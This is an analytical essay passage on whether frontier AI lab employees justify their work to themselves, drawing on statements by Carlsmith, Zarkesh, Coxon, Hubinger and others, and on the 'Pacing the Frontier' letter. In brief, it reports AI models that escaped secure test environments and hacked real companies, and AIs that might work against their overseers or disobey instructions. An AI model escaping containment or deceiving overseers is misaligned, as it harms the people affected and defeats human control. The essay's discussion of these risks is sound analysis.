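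In a version for lab staff, researchers could ask an employee to estimate how many attacks her company's model resisted in an outside test whose results she hadn't seen. Her estimate would already reflect any optimism she had when she joined, so that optimism would give her no further reason to believe a message that the true figure was higher. If she believed that message more readily than one saying the figure was lower, she would be favouring what she wanted to hear. The researchers could then check whether people with more unvested shares did this more. They couldn't use the method for the most important question, whether a rival would have done worse in the lab's place, because nobody knows the right answer to base the message on.

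### Private choices

The study of mortgage managers' homes is the obvious model for testing whether staff mean what they say. Cheng and colleagues compared 400 managers from the attendance list of an industry conference with 400 financial analysts and 400 lawyers. They paid particular attention to purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes, since people often buy a first home because they have reached a certain age or started a family.

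A researcher could compare lab staff with similarly paid engineers at other technology companies by asking both groups about retirement savings, plans for children and where they want to live. If lab staff who speak of extinction save for old age in the same way as the other engineers, they may not fully believe what they say. They may also be sensibly preparing for the possibility that everything turns out well, since someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe still sees an 80% chance of needing a pension.

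To find out whether staff approve of their own work, a researcher could ask what they advise friends who have job offers from the lab, and whether they donate to groups that want binding limits on the lab. Keeping the company's shares is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues preferred homes to employers' shares as evidence, partly because loyalty can affect what people do with the shares.

### Critics and leavers have stakes too

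Critics of the labs can also justify themselves. A campaigner's income, audience and reputation may all depend on the labs being dangerous. Someone who gave up a fortune to resign has a strong reason to believe the sacrifice was necessary, and someone who left for a competitor has a reason to think the competitor is better. Former employees who kept their vested shares have a financial reason to criticise the company less.

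Sorting affects audiences as well as workforces. Before a public event at Harvard described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the typical attendee put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at about 50%, compared with 5% for the typical AI researcher in a 2023 survey. The questions differed slightly and AI had advanced a great deal in between, but people who are worried about AI are also more likely to attend an event about it.

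The same arithmetic applies to critics. If a committed critic would condemn a lab's work 80% of the time when it is unacceptable and 60% of the time when it is acceptable, her condemnation lowers an outsider's probability that the work is acceptable from 50% to 43%. Adding one employee's endorsement brings it back to 50%.

Each side can easily dismiss the other as biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, warns that this is often unreasonable once we consider how people actually make such judgements, and argues for principled methods that we also apply to ourselves. An outsider who can't run any of these tests could at least give extra weight to people who speak against their own interests. If the outsider thought there was a 50% chance that a lab's work was acceptable, hearing the same critic say it was should raise that to 67%, compared with 57% after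 an employee's endorsement. The outsider should still ask what other motives the speaker might have, because a critic may be hoping for a job at the lab and an employee who objects may have just missed a promotion.

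## What do employees who stay say about the danger and their part in it?

An outsider should give more weight to an employee's public warning that AI could kill everyone than to her decision to keep working at a lab, because the warning goes against her interests and the decision serves them. Current staff have said a lot about the danger but fairly little about why they take part despite it. Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay on leaving his foundation job for Anthropic is the fullest public attempt to explain both the danger and the choice to take part.

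### Carlsmith's reasons for going

Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and the work made him more pessimistic. He sums the plan up as either getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. Luck would mean that aligning a superintelligence turns out to need little new science. Otherwise, people would have to hand the research to weaker AI systems that might be working against them, and they would struggle to check the work. They would also have to hurry, and a fatal mistake would leave no chance to try again. He thinks every company on track to build superintelligence is making this bet or a worse one. He writes that Anthropic itself could play an important role in human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face that.

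Carlsmith joined Anthropic mainly because he thought that helping to design Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do, and because he wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about from a distance. He raises a serious objection to the first reason, which is that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. A rule against taking over the world is easy to write, but nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that would reliably obey it. He gives the objection some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying.

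He defends the company by imagining the industry with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the version without it. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and many of its safety researchers would presumably be doing useful work at universities, non-profits or other labs. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would be very expensive. That leaves mostly benefits the company can provide fairly cheaply, such as publishing its research.

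He also needs a reason why someone might rightly work at Anthropic even if it does more harm than good. He accepts that a new employee will, by default, strengthen whatever her employer is already doing. But he thinks some people he knows are right to work at places he considers worse than Anthropic, and he feels the same about safety researchers at Anthropic, such as Hubinger and Ethan Perez. This is the weakest step in the essay, because people tend to think well of their acquaintances' work whether or not it does any good.

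Carlsmith thought he would probably push harder for regulation than the company did. He also thought it might one day have to leave the race unilaterally, and he wished he were more confident that it would. His views contradict the prediction that, if the mission encourages self-justification, staff should nearly always conclude that the company's plan is also the safest choice. He was frightened of AI and unsure of his own part in it, whereas selection should produce employees who are frightened but sure of their part.

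### His precautions

Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval for what he wrote about his work there, but could write freely about everything else if he made clear he was speaking only for himself. If he couldn't write as he wished, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. But he declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because they might be right.

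He published his opinions before he joined the company, so outsiders can check whether one of them has changed. Eight months after starting, he signed "Pacing the Frontier", and his comment there links to an essay he had published in March on restraining AI development for safety. He evidently still supported restraint. This is only mild evidence against persuasion by the lab, because people tend to stick to views they have published. It also doesn't show whether he has become more confident that his own job is worthwhile, a belief that having a stake should affect more.

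He was unusually frank about his shares. Besides hoping to give some away, he listed security, freedom in choosing later jobs, help for his family and perhaps children of his own. He also distinguished bias from a conflict of interest, in which an employee knows that a decision is bad for the world but prefers it because it is good for her. Listing the weaknesses in her own argument, which helped the students in the lawsuit experiment, would not resolve that conflict.

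He and his readers discussed paying safety staff the same total amount as their colleagues, but entirely in cash. He thought paying them less would be a poor substitute, because researchers who care about both safety and money would move to capabilities research. One reader saw an advantage in safety staff keeping their shares, because an employee who argues for a costly safety measure may persuade her colleagues more easily if she will lose money too.

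### What would make a lab stop?

Several readers questioned whether Carlsmith's actions matched his beliefs. One asked why he hadn't signed a public statement on superintelligence when several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had. The statement called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Carlsmith replied that he was still working out what kind of public support such a ban should require, and that he might sign later. Another reader pointed out that many Anthropic staff seemed to share his views, but that those views didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying.

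One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked what would have to happen for Anthropic to drop out. The essay gives no conditions. The reader quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, about what he would do if he ran an AI company. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If an AI might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody could tell, his decision would depend on whether announcing a pause would lead to regulation and persuade other companies to stop, or whether people would laugh and carry on.

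Karnofsky's answer is reasonable, but a lab is much more likely to face the uncertain case than the clear one. His decision would then depend on a guess about politics, which no test of the model could settle. NASA similarly stopped for obvious faults but not for ambiguous ones. His answer gives little help to an employee who wants to know in advance when her company would stop, or to anyone who wants to hold the company to it.

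### Hubinger, Marks and Nanda

The statements that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026 were much shorter than Carlsmith's essay and came from more senior people. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade and wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to align superintelligence. Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. Nolan reported that Marks also said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and pointed to models from more than one developer that had broken out of secure tests and hacked real companies.

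Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". He said this in a video for Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

None of these remarks explains why the speaker stays. Hubinger's comes closest by defending Anthropic's efforts, while Marks explained why companies keep building. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described Hubinger's reply as "not hypocrisy but a trap", since nobody believes they can stop alone. That describes Anthropic's position better than Hubinger's. If Anthropic stopped, it might hand the lead to a careless rival, but Hubinger could resign without doing so. His best reason to stay would be that his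 research is useful, which may well be true.

The timing of the two Anthropic statements counts against the prediction that staff who own shares will be especially reluctant to doubt their company when a large payout is near. When Hubinger and Marks wrote, Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, according to Nolan. Perhaps five weeks before a possible listing was an awkward time to say publicly that the company had no plan for superintelligence. But neither questioned whether Anthropic should be building its models, which is the doubt their shares should discourage most.

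Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Staff had been exchanging such figures for years. Familiarity may have dulled their reaction, as NASA grew used to repeated O-ring damage, but they may still care about the danger, as a doctor can discuss death calmly and still care about it.

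The estimates also vary widely. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Hubinger's alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 70% risk over three years is about 33% a year. Williams's condition explains some of the difference, but people with similar access to the evidence evidently interpret it very differently.

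### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but that OpenAI's had not taken them in deeply. Some people at OpenAI clearly have. Hieu Pham wrote in February 2026 that he finally felt the existential threat from AI (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said in one of the Palisade videos that the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

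OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a strong admission from someone in that job, but "much longer" sets no date, so a lab could agree with him and still train its next model at full speed. OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, less than two weeks before Pachocki's remark was in the news. Hadfield of Anthropic also set no date when he wrote that the pace was not dangerous yet.

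Opinion at Meta seems more mixed. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on its platform for safety tests, expects superhuman AI within three to ten years and doesn't think the means to control it will be ready. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist, thinks the most likely outcomes are good but considers the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously. An anonymous colleague thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of the best models and worried more about ordinary models attacking badly defended hospitals.

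Interviews may reach more staff who think the danger is small than petitions do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who used to. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But one lab researcher thought automation would be gradual and had already begun. Another expected AI to reach some of the feared thresholds without much happening, and thought banning progress in advance might do harm.

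These people may be right. They may also have taken the first of the three routes to "acceptably safe", which is to believe that the danger is small. The interviews took place before the models of 2026 and the summer's escapes from test environments, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

Employees of xAI have said almost nothing about this publicly. Elon Musk has explained why he builds AI, but his reasons are poor evidence of what his engineers think.

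### What the letter's signatories asked for

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is the closest thing to a collective statement by lab staff. Its signatories wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not call for a pause. The letter had 1,324 signatures when Willison wrote about it.

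Someone identified as Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. His figures appear in a post by thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the first column below comes from the slightly earlier count by akrolsmir:

| | Signatures in akrolsmir's count | Signatures in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
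|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | | | |

An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to have signed as an OpenAI employee and five times as likely as one at Google DeepMind. The gap with DeepMind is probably larger, since some of Google's signatories work in other parts of the company. Worried people gathering at Anthropic could explain this ranking, but so could a better-organised campaign there. thezvi found xAI conspicuously absent.

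Over 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed the letter by that evening. Many may not have heard of it or may have disliked its wording, so not signing doesn't mean they disagreed.

Signing was also less daring than it may look, because most signatories were agreeing with their employer. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories chose to remain anonymous, which suggests that nearly a quarter saw some risk in giving their names.

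### What the signatories wrote

Seventy people added public comments on the first day. About 20 of them blamed competition, usually describing a race that no company can leave on its own. Others wanted more time for society to adapt or for oversight methods to catch up with the models. A few worried about the dangers of a slowdown as well as those of AI. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good and wanted governments to plan it properly in advance, and Luke Drago of the startup Thinking Machines worried that a slowdown might give a few people too much power.

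If staff relied on the replacement argument, they would probably contrast their own lab with a worse one. Marks's reference to "less responsible" competitors fits this, but the 70 comments mostly don't. None described the writer's own lab as the careful one. Only three mentioned China by name, and two of those expressed hope for cooperation with it. However, people signing a letter alongside their competitors may be more polite about them than they are in private.

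Blaming a race can still be comfortable, because no single person or company is responsible for it. Swante Scholz was the only commenter who wrote that his own company was contributing to the problem. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, but did not say how he reconciled this with a job that makes models more powerful. Nobody had asked him to, and petition comments are a poor place for such an explanation, but nearly all of them lack one.

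A comment by Grace Atwood of Anthropic fits the prediction about the mission very well. She complained that safety gets only brief attention before everyone returns to the race, but added that slowing down "does not mean decrease pace of research and development". She wanted the industry to redirect more of its abilities towards safety research and make safety part of the race. Her proposal may be a good one, but under it a lab could count as slowing down while developing AI as fast as before.

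### An excuse or a sound answer?

The signatories asked for a rule that would bind their employers, even as they helped those employers compete without it. These positions can be consistent. A factory owner who would lose her business if she alone cleaned up may sincerely want a law that makes every factory clean up.

Suppose a lab and its rival can each either slow down or race, and that the lab values the outcomes as follows:

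| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

The lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival has the same preferences, both race, and each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down won't solve it, because each lab would gain by breaking its word. The right response is then to ask a government to enforce a limit, and racing in the meantime doesn't make the request insincere.

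But people who are as frightened as Hubinger should value the outcomes differently. Suppose that racing while its rival slows down adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would lower the lab's payoff by 20. Racing is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 the lab would get by slowing down too. The lab now prefers to slow down if it can be confident that its rival will. It needs a way to check what the rival is doing, but there is much less need for anyone to punish the lab for cheating.

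Irving made roughly this objection when he told Reuters that AI companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", and that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down. Alex Zhao of OpenAI partly agreed. He wrote beside his signature that coordination between American labs was feasible and might even be straightforward, but he thought an arms race with China was the greater threat.

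There are good replies to Irving. Carlsmith notes that some developers seem ready to race whatever others do. For them, racing alone is still worth 4, and only outside force would hold them back. Stephanie Chan of Google pointed out that competition law can make it hard for companies to agree to slow down. Both are reasons to involve a government, but they don't justify a lab going as fast as it can while it waits, since it can stay near the front without using every week it might gain.

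The call for outside limits is a sound answer to a real problem, but it also serves as a justification when it replaces steps the employee or her company could take alone, such as moving from capabilities to safety research or publishing the conditions under which the company would slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

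*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that offers a way to tell the two apart. Researchers at labs including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would promise to walk out together, but only once an agreed condition was met. Someone who stays only because she can't stop the race by herself should find the pledge attractive, since nobody would have to act alone. She might still refuse because she distrusts the others who pledged or thinks the labs would replace them all. But if most of the people who signed the letter refused the pledge without giving a reason like these, the race would seem less likely to be why they stay.

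### How typical are they?

There seems to be no representative survey of what frontier lab staff think about the danger or their own part in it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to report wrongdoing, has surveyed employees of frontier developers, but about the obstacles to speaking up, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. There are much larger surveys of the wider field, whose respondents are less worried than the people quoted so far.

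*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which the team believes is the largest yet. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threats were not the main concern. Respondents came from industry, universities and government in more than 90 countries, so frontier lab staff can have been only a small part of the sample. They answered in the summer of 2024, before most of the progress that alarmed the letter's signatories.

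When asked directly about extinction in the 2023 survey, the typical respondent gave it a 5% chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Most also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Someone can therefore call herself an optimist about AI and still roughly share Hubinger's estimate.

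Opinion may have shifted since the letter. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a much stronger position than the letter's, but most people in the field don't work at a frontier lab.

Two impressions of the labs suggest that their most outspoken employees are more worried than the average employee. Axios wrote in February that most people at these companies were still optimistic about steering AI safely, though it gave no figures. Carlsmith thought he was much more worried about losing control of AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders. He formed that impression before he started working there, and it seems to conflict with Marks's later remark that concern rises with seniority.

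The interviews by Field and colleagues also give reason to doubt that employees' alarm shows independent judgement. A current lab researcher told them that the leaders talked openly about the dangers and encouraged staff to think about them. Another contrasted this with academia, where people worried that discussing them would lose them funding. An Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone is agreeing with her chief executive. It would be much harder for her to say that Anthropic should stop whether or not its rivals do, and none of the 22 Anthropic employees who commented on the letter said that.

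## What do former employees say about how they reasoned?

People who have left a lab no longer need its leaders' approval, so they can more easily ask whether the company should exist. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to operate a computer, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He resigned around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how he had justified the work to himself, which hardly any other former employee has done in public.

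### How staying ahead came to feel like altruism

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and were willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks the company selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But someone who believes that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

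Suppose a team finds a worrying behaviour in a new model and asks for two months to study it. At an ordinary company, a manager might object that the delay would cost sales, and the team would recognise this as a commercial argument. At Anthropic, a manager could object that the delay would let OpenAI get ahead, which would be worse for everyone. The manager might be right, but the same objection applies to every later delay, so the company could turn down each one for an unselfish reason and end up far less careful than anyone there intended.

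Zarkesh sees something like this in the company's history. In his account, its leaders were at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later they came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The middle stage matches what Anthropic published in 2023, and Amodei's recent essay on the advantages of leading is at least consistent with the last stage. Zarkesh worked at the company for nearly two years, so he saw part of the change.

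He credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He also praises it for letting outside evaluators work among its staff, delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

Even so, he finds Anthropic's overall effect on the world hard to justify. He thinks it sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by pressuring OpenAI and Google, and by making models that Chinese companies could learn from through distillation (training one model on another's answers). These claims depend on what other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Someone who ran a research infrastructure team can't know that much better than the rest of us, but he is better placed to describe how people inside the company reasoned.

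### The cost of thinking better of a rival

Much of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to distrust its competitors' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI. If its staff saw OpenAI more charitably, they would find it harder to defend their own haste on safety grounds.

The earlier arithmetic for labs A and B shows how strong this incentive could be. Lowering B's risk from 30% to 20% was enough to turn A's effect from good to bad. An employee of A who lowered her estimate of B's risk by that much would go from believing that her share of the work saves 160,000 lives on average to believing that it causes 160,000 deaths. Few people would do this calculation, but they might still not welcome good news about a competitor.

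Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse. As other labs came to share many of Anthropic's concerns, he found the possibility harder to dismiss. He describes a position where "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". This is close to the prediction that people who took a job to protect humanity would experience doubts about the mission as doubts about their own character.

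Zarkesh's account may also explain why no one who commented on the July letter described their own lab as the careful one. If he is right, some Anthropic employees think worse of OpenAI than they were willing to write next to the signatures of 330 OpenAI employees.

An incentive to think badly of OpenAI is a reason to check what Anthropic's staff think of it, but we can't infer from the incentive how wrong they are. A low opinion of a rival can still be accurate. Several of Anthropic's founders formed theirs from working at OpenAI, and in the experiments on self-serving beliefs, the people with the most to gain from cynicism were about right.

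OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of text and so roughly indicate how capable it is before further training. Labs guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that other labs would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" because the labs could use such figures to agree on a pace of development. He accepts that OpenAI may favour the measure because it would suit its competitive position, and that the figures are only a rough guide to harm, since later training and safety filters change what a model does.

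An Anthropic employee could therefore make good technical objections to OpenAI's measure. Zarkesh expects almost any way of pacing development to face reasonable objections, and thinks Anthropic may struggle to tell these apart from its wish to stay ahead. On Kunda's account, motivated reasoning is easiest when many respectable arguments are available.

*顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that while Zarkesh was finishing the letter, Amodei published a 4,033-word essay on pacing that welcomed OpenAI's disclosure in a single sentence. This is weak evidence of hostility, because the essay was mostly about Anthropic's own plans. A better test would be to show Anthropic's staff the next such proposal without naming the lab behind it.

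EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's further argument that the example Anthropic sets through its "Race to the Top" may have little effect on labs that don't trust or cooperate with it. He joined expecting Anthropic to be the responsible lab once AGI arrived and to unite the industry around safety. 新智元 reports that he still admires Amodei's foresight about the risks but thinks the company has turned its most important peers into opponents, and that he would like Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking.

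### What he noticed only after leaving

Zarkesh had begun to doubt the company while he still worked there, but he writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". He blames this partly on having intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who shared many of his biases. In the three months after he resigned, he had hundreds of conversations with journalists, staff at other labs and people in AI safety, and was surprised by how much his perspective shifted.

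This resembles Jay Bailey's discovery that the pay at a frontier lab had been influencing him, but it is harder to interpret because Bailey had changed only one thing. When Zarkesh resigned, his income, colleagues and daily work all changed, and OpenAI was changing too. Any of these changes could have altered his opinion. The people he talked to also had their own interests, since employees of rival labs want to seem responsible and journalists value an insider with doubts. Still, someone who listens to several groups with conflicting interests is more likely to notice a shared bias than someone who listens to only one group.

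Zarkesh reports that he became more convinced of his reservations after he quit. He may have been seeing the company more clearly, but people often think better of an option once they have chosen it, and he may have needed to believe that he was right to go. He criticises his own reasoning along with the company's and thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good, which supports the first explanation. Someone who badly needed to justify resigning would probably have condemned the company more thoroughly. But he was writing to former colleagues whom he hoped to persuade, and harsh criticism would have made them less likely to listen.

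Money doesn't obviously explain his change of mind. He worked at Anthropic well beyond the six months that new staff wait for their first shares, so he probably left with some, and if he still has them, his criticism could cost him money. He says he resigned over some of these doubts about three months before the letter, although the letter itself appeared a week after trading in the shares began, when the earlier prediction about payouts would have us expect doubts.

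Neither Anthropic nor any of his former colleagues appears to have published a reply so far.

### Coxon's two patterns

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, within weeks of Zarkesh, after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but are locked in a race because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

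If Coxon is right, there is less self-justification to explain at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because people who haven't taken in the danger don't need a reason for contributing to it. The July letter gives this some support, since OpenAI employees were about a third as likely to sign it as Anthropic employees. But Coxon wrote "many", not "all", and an engineer may avoid thinking about extinction because she suspects what she would conclude.

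Coxon's account of Anthropic rests on little experience. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Mills that he had been there for four months. That is still short, though a newcomer from a rival company may notice assumptions that colleagues who have been there for several years no longer see. Marks, who still works at Anthropic, gave a similar explanation, which lends Coxon's account some support, although Marks was replying to Coxon's thread and not speaking independently.

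In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to, such as skipped steps in oversight. He added that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh, who stayed much longer, thinks competition has already led the company to weaken some of its safety policies. The two may have had different things in mind, because a company can relax its procedures and still follow all of them.

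Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain if the company's valuation rose. This counts against the prediction that people will put off such doubts until a payout. He did keep his OpenAI shares, which made it easier to give up the Anthropic ones. The OpenAI shares could gain value if Anthropic suffered, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so he was probably not trying to promote OpenAI.

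He doesn't explain in his thread why he thought it was acceptable to spend three years making models more powerful. The closest he comes is asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He may once have told himself the same thing, but he doesn't say that he did, so the thread is better evidence about the people around him than about his own reasoning.

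### How the companies answered him

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a technology blog, reports that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." His essay of the day before had shared Coxon's main worries about the technology, but not the remedy. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training.

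paddo concluded that agreeing with Coxon had cost Amodei nothing and changed nothing. That was fair in mid-September, but within three months Anthropic had delayed its next frontier training run, which is costly for a company in a race. We can't tell how much Coxon's resignation had to do with it.

Amodei was less forthcoming when Anderson Cooper of CNN asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to an answer was to call the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety gives Amodei's reading a little support, but the first post in Coxon's thread had named both companies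 and called neither of them responsible. If So8res describes the exchange fairly, Amodei was reluctant to spell out the danger or to accept that a former employee was criticising Anthropic's part in it.

### Wanting to be seen as good

Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, recalls being paralysed there by a mixture of fear and greed. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he argues that people at the company will generally do whatever makes it more powerful, as long as they don't look like the bad guys, or at least look no worse than Sam Altman.

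He thinks people at Anthropic want more than good publicity. They want to be seen as good by themselves, by one another, by thinkers they admire and by history, and he thinks the company makes serious sacrifices for this. He also thinks many individuals there are wholeheartedly trying to do good. But he argues that thousands of people can coordinate only around a very short message, and that Anthropic's is "we are the good guys". He makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity.

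When employees judge their company by whether it is safer than a rival, its safety can decline without anyone noticing. Suppose the risk is 15% if Anthropic leads and 30% if its rival leads. If both companies become less careful and the figures rise to 20% and 35%, everyone is in more danger, but Anthropic's staff can feel as good about themselves as before because their company is still 15 points better than the rival.

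Vendrov also recalls that Anthropic's policy team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI. He describes this as a bid for a share of American power, though team members could honestly have described it as public service, since governments need advice from people who understand the technology. Both descriptions could be true, but a team that sees its work only as public service may never ask how much influence a private company should have.

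The weakness of Vendrov's theory is that it can explain almost anything. If Anthropic makes an expensive sacrifice that nobody outside hears about, he can reply that its staff wanted to look good to themselves. A better test is whether the company would do the right thing even if it made a rival look good, such as adopting a measure that OpenAI had proposed. He also describes the company when it had far fewer employees, and he makes clear that he is imagining the scene in which the founders decide to start it.

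### When people notice the gap

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025 until he left in February 2026. In the farewell letter he posted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote affectionately of his colleagues and praised their integrity and willingness to make difficult decisions. But he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. He said people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

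He gave no examples. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) read it as a moral resignation rather than an act of whistleblowing. Gizmodo asked Anthropic for comment but had received no response by publication.

Sharma's letter suggests that some staff act against their own judgement, or feel close to doing so, without having persuaded themselves that all is well. This seems different from self-justification, in which people change their beliefs to fit their work and stop seeing a conflict with their values. Sharma kept seeing the conflict. A lab would need to give better evidence to staff who have deceived themselves, but staff who know what they ought to do and feel unable to do it would need protection from the pressure.

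In the same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI, wrote in the New York Times about advertising in ChatGPT and said she had "deep reservations" about the company's strategy. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that ads based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She also thought OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep people using the product. She was worried about the kind of gradual slippage that Vaughan found at NASA, though she was not writing about extinction.

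### Leaving one lab for another

The best-known departures of 2024 were from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who left that May, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted by paddo). He had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he joined Anthropic within weeks, so he evidently still thought it acceptable to work at a lab that builds frontier models.

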